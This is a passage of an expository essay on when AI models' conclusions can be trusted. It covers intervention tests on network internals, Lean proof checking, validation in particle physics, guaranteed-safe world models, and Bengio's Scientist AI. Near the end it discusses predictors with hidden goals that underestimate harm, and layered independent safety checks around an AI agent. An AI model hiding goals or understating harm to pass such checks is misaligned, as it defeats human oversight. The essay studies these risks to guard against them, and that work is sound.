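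A model's past record is also a weaker guide to its future performance when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The record is weaker still when someone is trying to make the system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

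A model's causal conclusions can be trusted only if its record includes interventions. Correct predictions about ordinary nights, however many, are no evidence that the model of the theatre company will be right on the night of the virus.

### Interventions on the world and on the model

An experiment can support a model's conclusion regardless of how the model reached it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam's software stored competing hypotheses in logical form and selected experiments that would distinguish between them. The robot ran the experiments, and the software then revised the probability of each hypothesis.

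King adds that nature, though often hard to understand, doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. Even so, an experiment can favour a false hypothesis if the true one isn't among those considered, a problem that also affects certificates of agreement between causal models. Some interventions are also impossible. Cosmologists, for example, can observe only one universe and can't restart it with different amounts of matter.

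Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal variables. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing corresponding parts of the two has corresponding effects. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it first adds two of them and stores the sum in a particular group of units. We can test this in four steps.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It answers 6.
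2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the values of the units. If we are right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the values of those units with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the new answer with 9 + 3 = 12.

Repeating this with many pairs of inputs shows how often the network behaves like the simpler model. If a network has learned the theatre company's graph, changing the units for the food should change its predictions for both actors, but changing the units for the leading lady's illness should not change its prediction for the leading man. Researchers ran this general kind of test when they changed the Othello network's internal picture of the board.

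Such a test covers only the inputs the researchers try. It can also mislead if they use a powerful second network to find the stored sum, because the second network might do the addition itself. Even a perfect match shows only how the network calculates, and the calculation may not fit the world. For example, a network could match, in every test, a model in which coin X copies coin Y, although in reality Y copies X.

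### A checker with its own axioms

In mathematics, a model's proof can be checked, so trusting it need not depend on the model's own principles. In Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, every step must follow from axioms or from results already proved, and a separate program checks the steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to do it. *AI and World Models* (2026) also points out that reliable conventional software can verify proofs that neural networks propose.

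Two results from the same model can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how they can be checked. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI released in October 2026. Many came with Lean proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader doesn't need to know what the model learned in training or how well it reasons about other problems. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, a mathematician needs to check the argument, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI warns of possible errors in those results.

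Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may not mean what its writer intended. If a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a valid proof even though the theorem is worthless. Someone still has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

Empirical claims about causes have no equivalent checker. In the drug example, the same hospital records imply that the drug lowers survival under one causal graph and raises it under another. A program could verify both calculations, since each follows correctly from its graph. To decide between them, the program would need the right graph as an axiom, but the two sides disagree about which graph is right. A checker with general causal axioms could reject an answer in which an effect precedes its cause, but both answers about the drug would pass.

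King writes that mathematicians establish claims by proof and empirical scientists by experiment. Grosso and colleagues find no counterpart to the proof checker Lean for analyses in physics, where correctness is probabilistic and often becomes clear only in hindsight. They see this as a particular problem for AI agents that carry out whole analyses. An agent working with Lean can try many bold ideas because Lean catches the failures. In physics, a wrong analysis can produce a plausible result, and checking an agent's work can be as hard as doing it.

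### Assumptions in a simulation

Grosso and colleagues think it is increasingly impractical to guarantee the statistical behaviour of very large models in advance, and recommend testing them after training. In particle physics, most of the assumptions are then in the simulations. Physicists simulate collisions and the detector's response, so they know the right answer for every simulated event and can measure how often a model finds it. They also use real data from control regions, where they expect no new particles.

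One objection is that these tests assume what they are supposed to establish. A simulation can misrepresent the detector, and a control region may contain something unexpected. A network can learn quirks of the simulation and still pass every test on simulated events. Discoveries would come from phenomena that no one has yet observed, and nobody can test a model on those.

Grosso and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to be perfect in every role. Suppose the real data contain 100 events of some kind, and a network finds 80 of them. Physicists divide 80 by the network's efficiency, the fraction of such events it finds, and get 80/0.8, or 100. If the network finds only 60, they divide by 0.6 and still get 100, though with more statistical uncertainty. A wrong estimate of the efficiency does more damage than a low efficiency. If the efficiency is 60% in simulation but only 50% on real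 data, physicists get 50/0.6, or about 83. The effort should therefore go into checking the efficiency on independent real data rather than into explaining every decision.

Grosso and colleagues also recommend that AI agents develop an analysis using only simulated events and apply it to the real data at the end. An agent that adjusts its analysis while looking at the real data can turn a chance fluctuation into an apparent discovery. These precautions reduce the risk, but they acknowledge that no verification gives an absolute guarantee.

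### Assumptions in an explicit world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to move the assumptions into a model that people can inspect. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is below some bound. The proof can cover an AI system whose workings nobody understands, but it holds only relative to the world model, which might be anything from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to a causal model that experts have fully audited.

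They consider human behaviour especially hard to model both readably and accurately. They suggest describing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. For example, the world model might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If a car needs two seconds to stop, the proof has to show that the car always stays more than 6 metres plus its own stopping distance from the pedestrian. A child running at 5 metres per second can cover 10 metres in that time, so the car could still hit the child even if the proof contains no mistake.

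Critics might say that the world is too complex for any such model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The first is that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula is sound, but ε has to be estimated, for example from a record of predictions or a series of experiments. A proof therefore doesn't replace those grounds for trust.

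They also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This answer is less convincing, because the system's knowledge could be spread over billions of parameters in a form that no person or verifier can use, and because a system can cause serious accidents without predicting the world well.

Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets people see what those beliefs are. That seems right, and it is an advantage. An engineer who reads "at most 3 metres per second" can measure how fast children run. If a network learned the same limit from its training data, the engineer might not know it was there.

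### Assumptions in a prior over theories

Instead of relying on one world model, a system can average over many. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own and would only estimate probabilities. One part would generate causal theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over them:

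p(answer | data) = Σ p(answer | theory) × p(theory | data).

The second factor is proportional to the theory's prior times the probability of the data under the theory. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down.

The assumptions are therefore in the prior, especially in the language the theories are written in. If theory A takes 100 bits to write down and theory B takes 110, A starts out 1,024 times as probable. In a language with a short name for B's central concept, B might take only 95 bits and start out 32 times as probable as A. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and acknowledge that whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories is still open.

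New evidence can outweigh such a preference only if the theories predict different observations. The two theories about the copied coins predict the same observations, so if one has a shorter description, observing more tosses will never remove its advantage, and only an intervention could.

Averaging protects against one effect of underspecification. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one implies that an action is harmless and the other gives it a 20% chance of causing serious harm. Ordinary training may settle on the first theory by accident. Averaging the two predictions gives a 10% chance of serious harm, so a safety rule that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance would block this one.

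However, the average can include only theories that the system has found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, because nobody can be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest including every theory that human scientists have proposed and using more computation to find others. Including the known theories ensures that the system doesn't overlook them, but the true theory may be unknown to everyone. They accept this limit and note that human science has it too.

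*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the proposal that focuses on honesty. The system records most texts as claims that someone made, rather than as facts. It treats a sentence such as "this drug is safe" as evidence about both the drug and the person who wrote it, and separately estimates whether the claim is true. Training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. One assumption is that such predictors are very rare among those that training could produce.

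The proof by Bengio and colleagues is about hidden goals, and they explicitly leave out harm from honest errors. They measure honesty against the ideal Bayesian answer, which can be false if there is too little data or the prior is bad. The paper also sets requirements for telling claims apart from facts but does not give a finished method for separating them.

*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats such a predictor as one safeguard among several. If an AI agent proposes a software update, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, another program compares them with fixed safety limits, and partly independent checks look for what the predictor missed. The more independent these checks are, the more they help. Suppose the predictor and a separate test each miss one harmful update in 100. If their misses are unrelated, only one harmful update in 10,000 will get past both. But if half of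 each one's misses come from the same false assumption about the software, at least one in 200 will.
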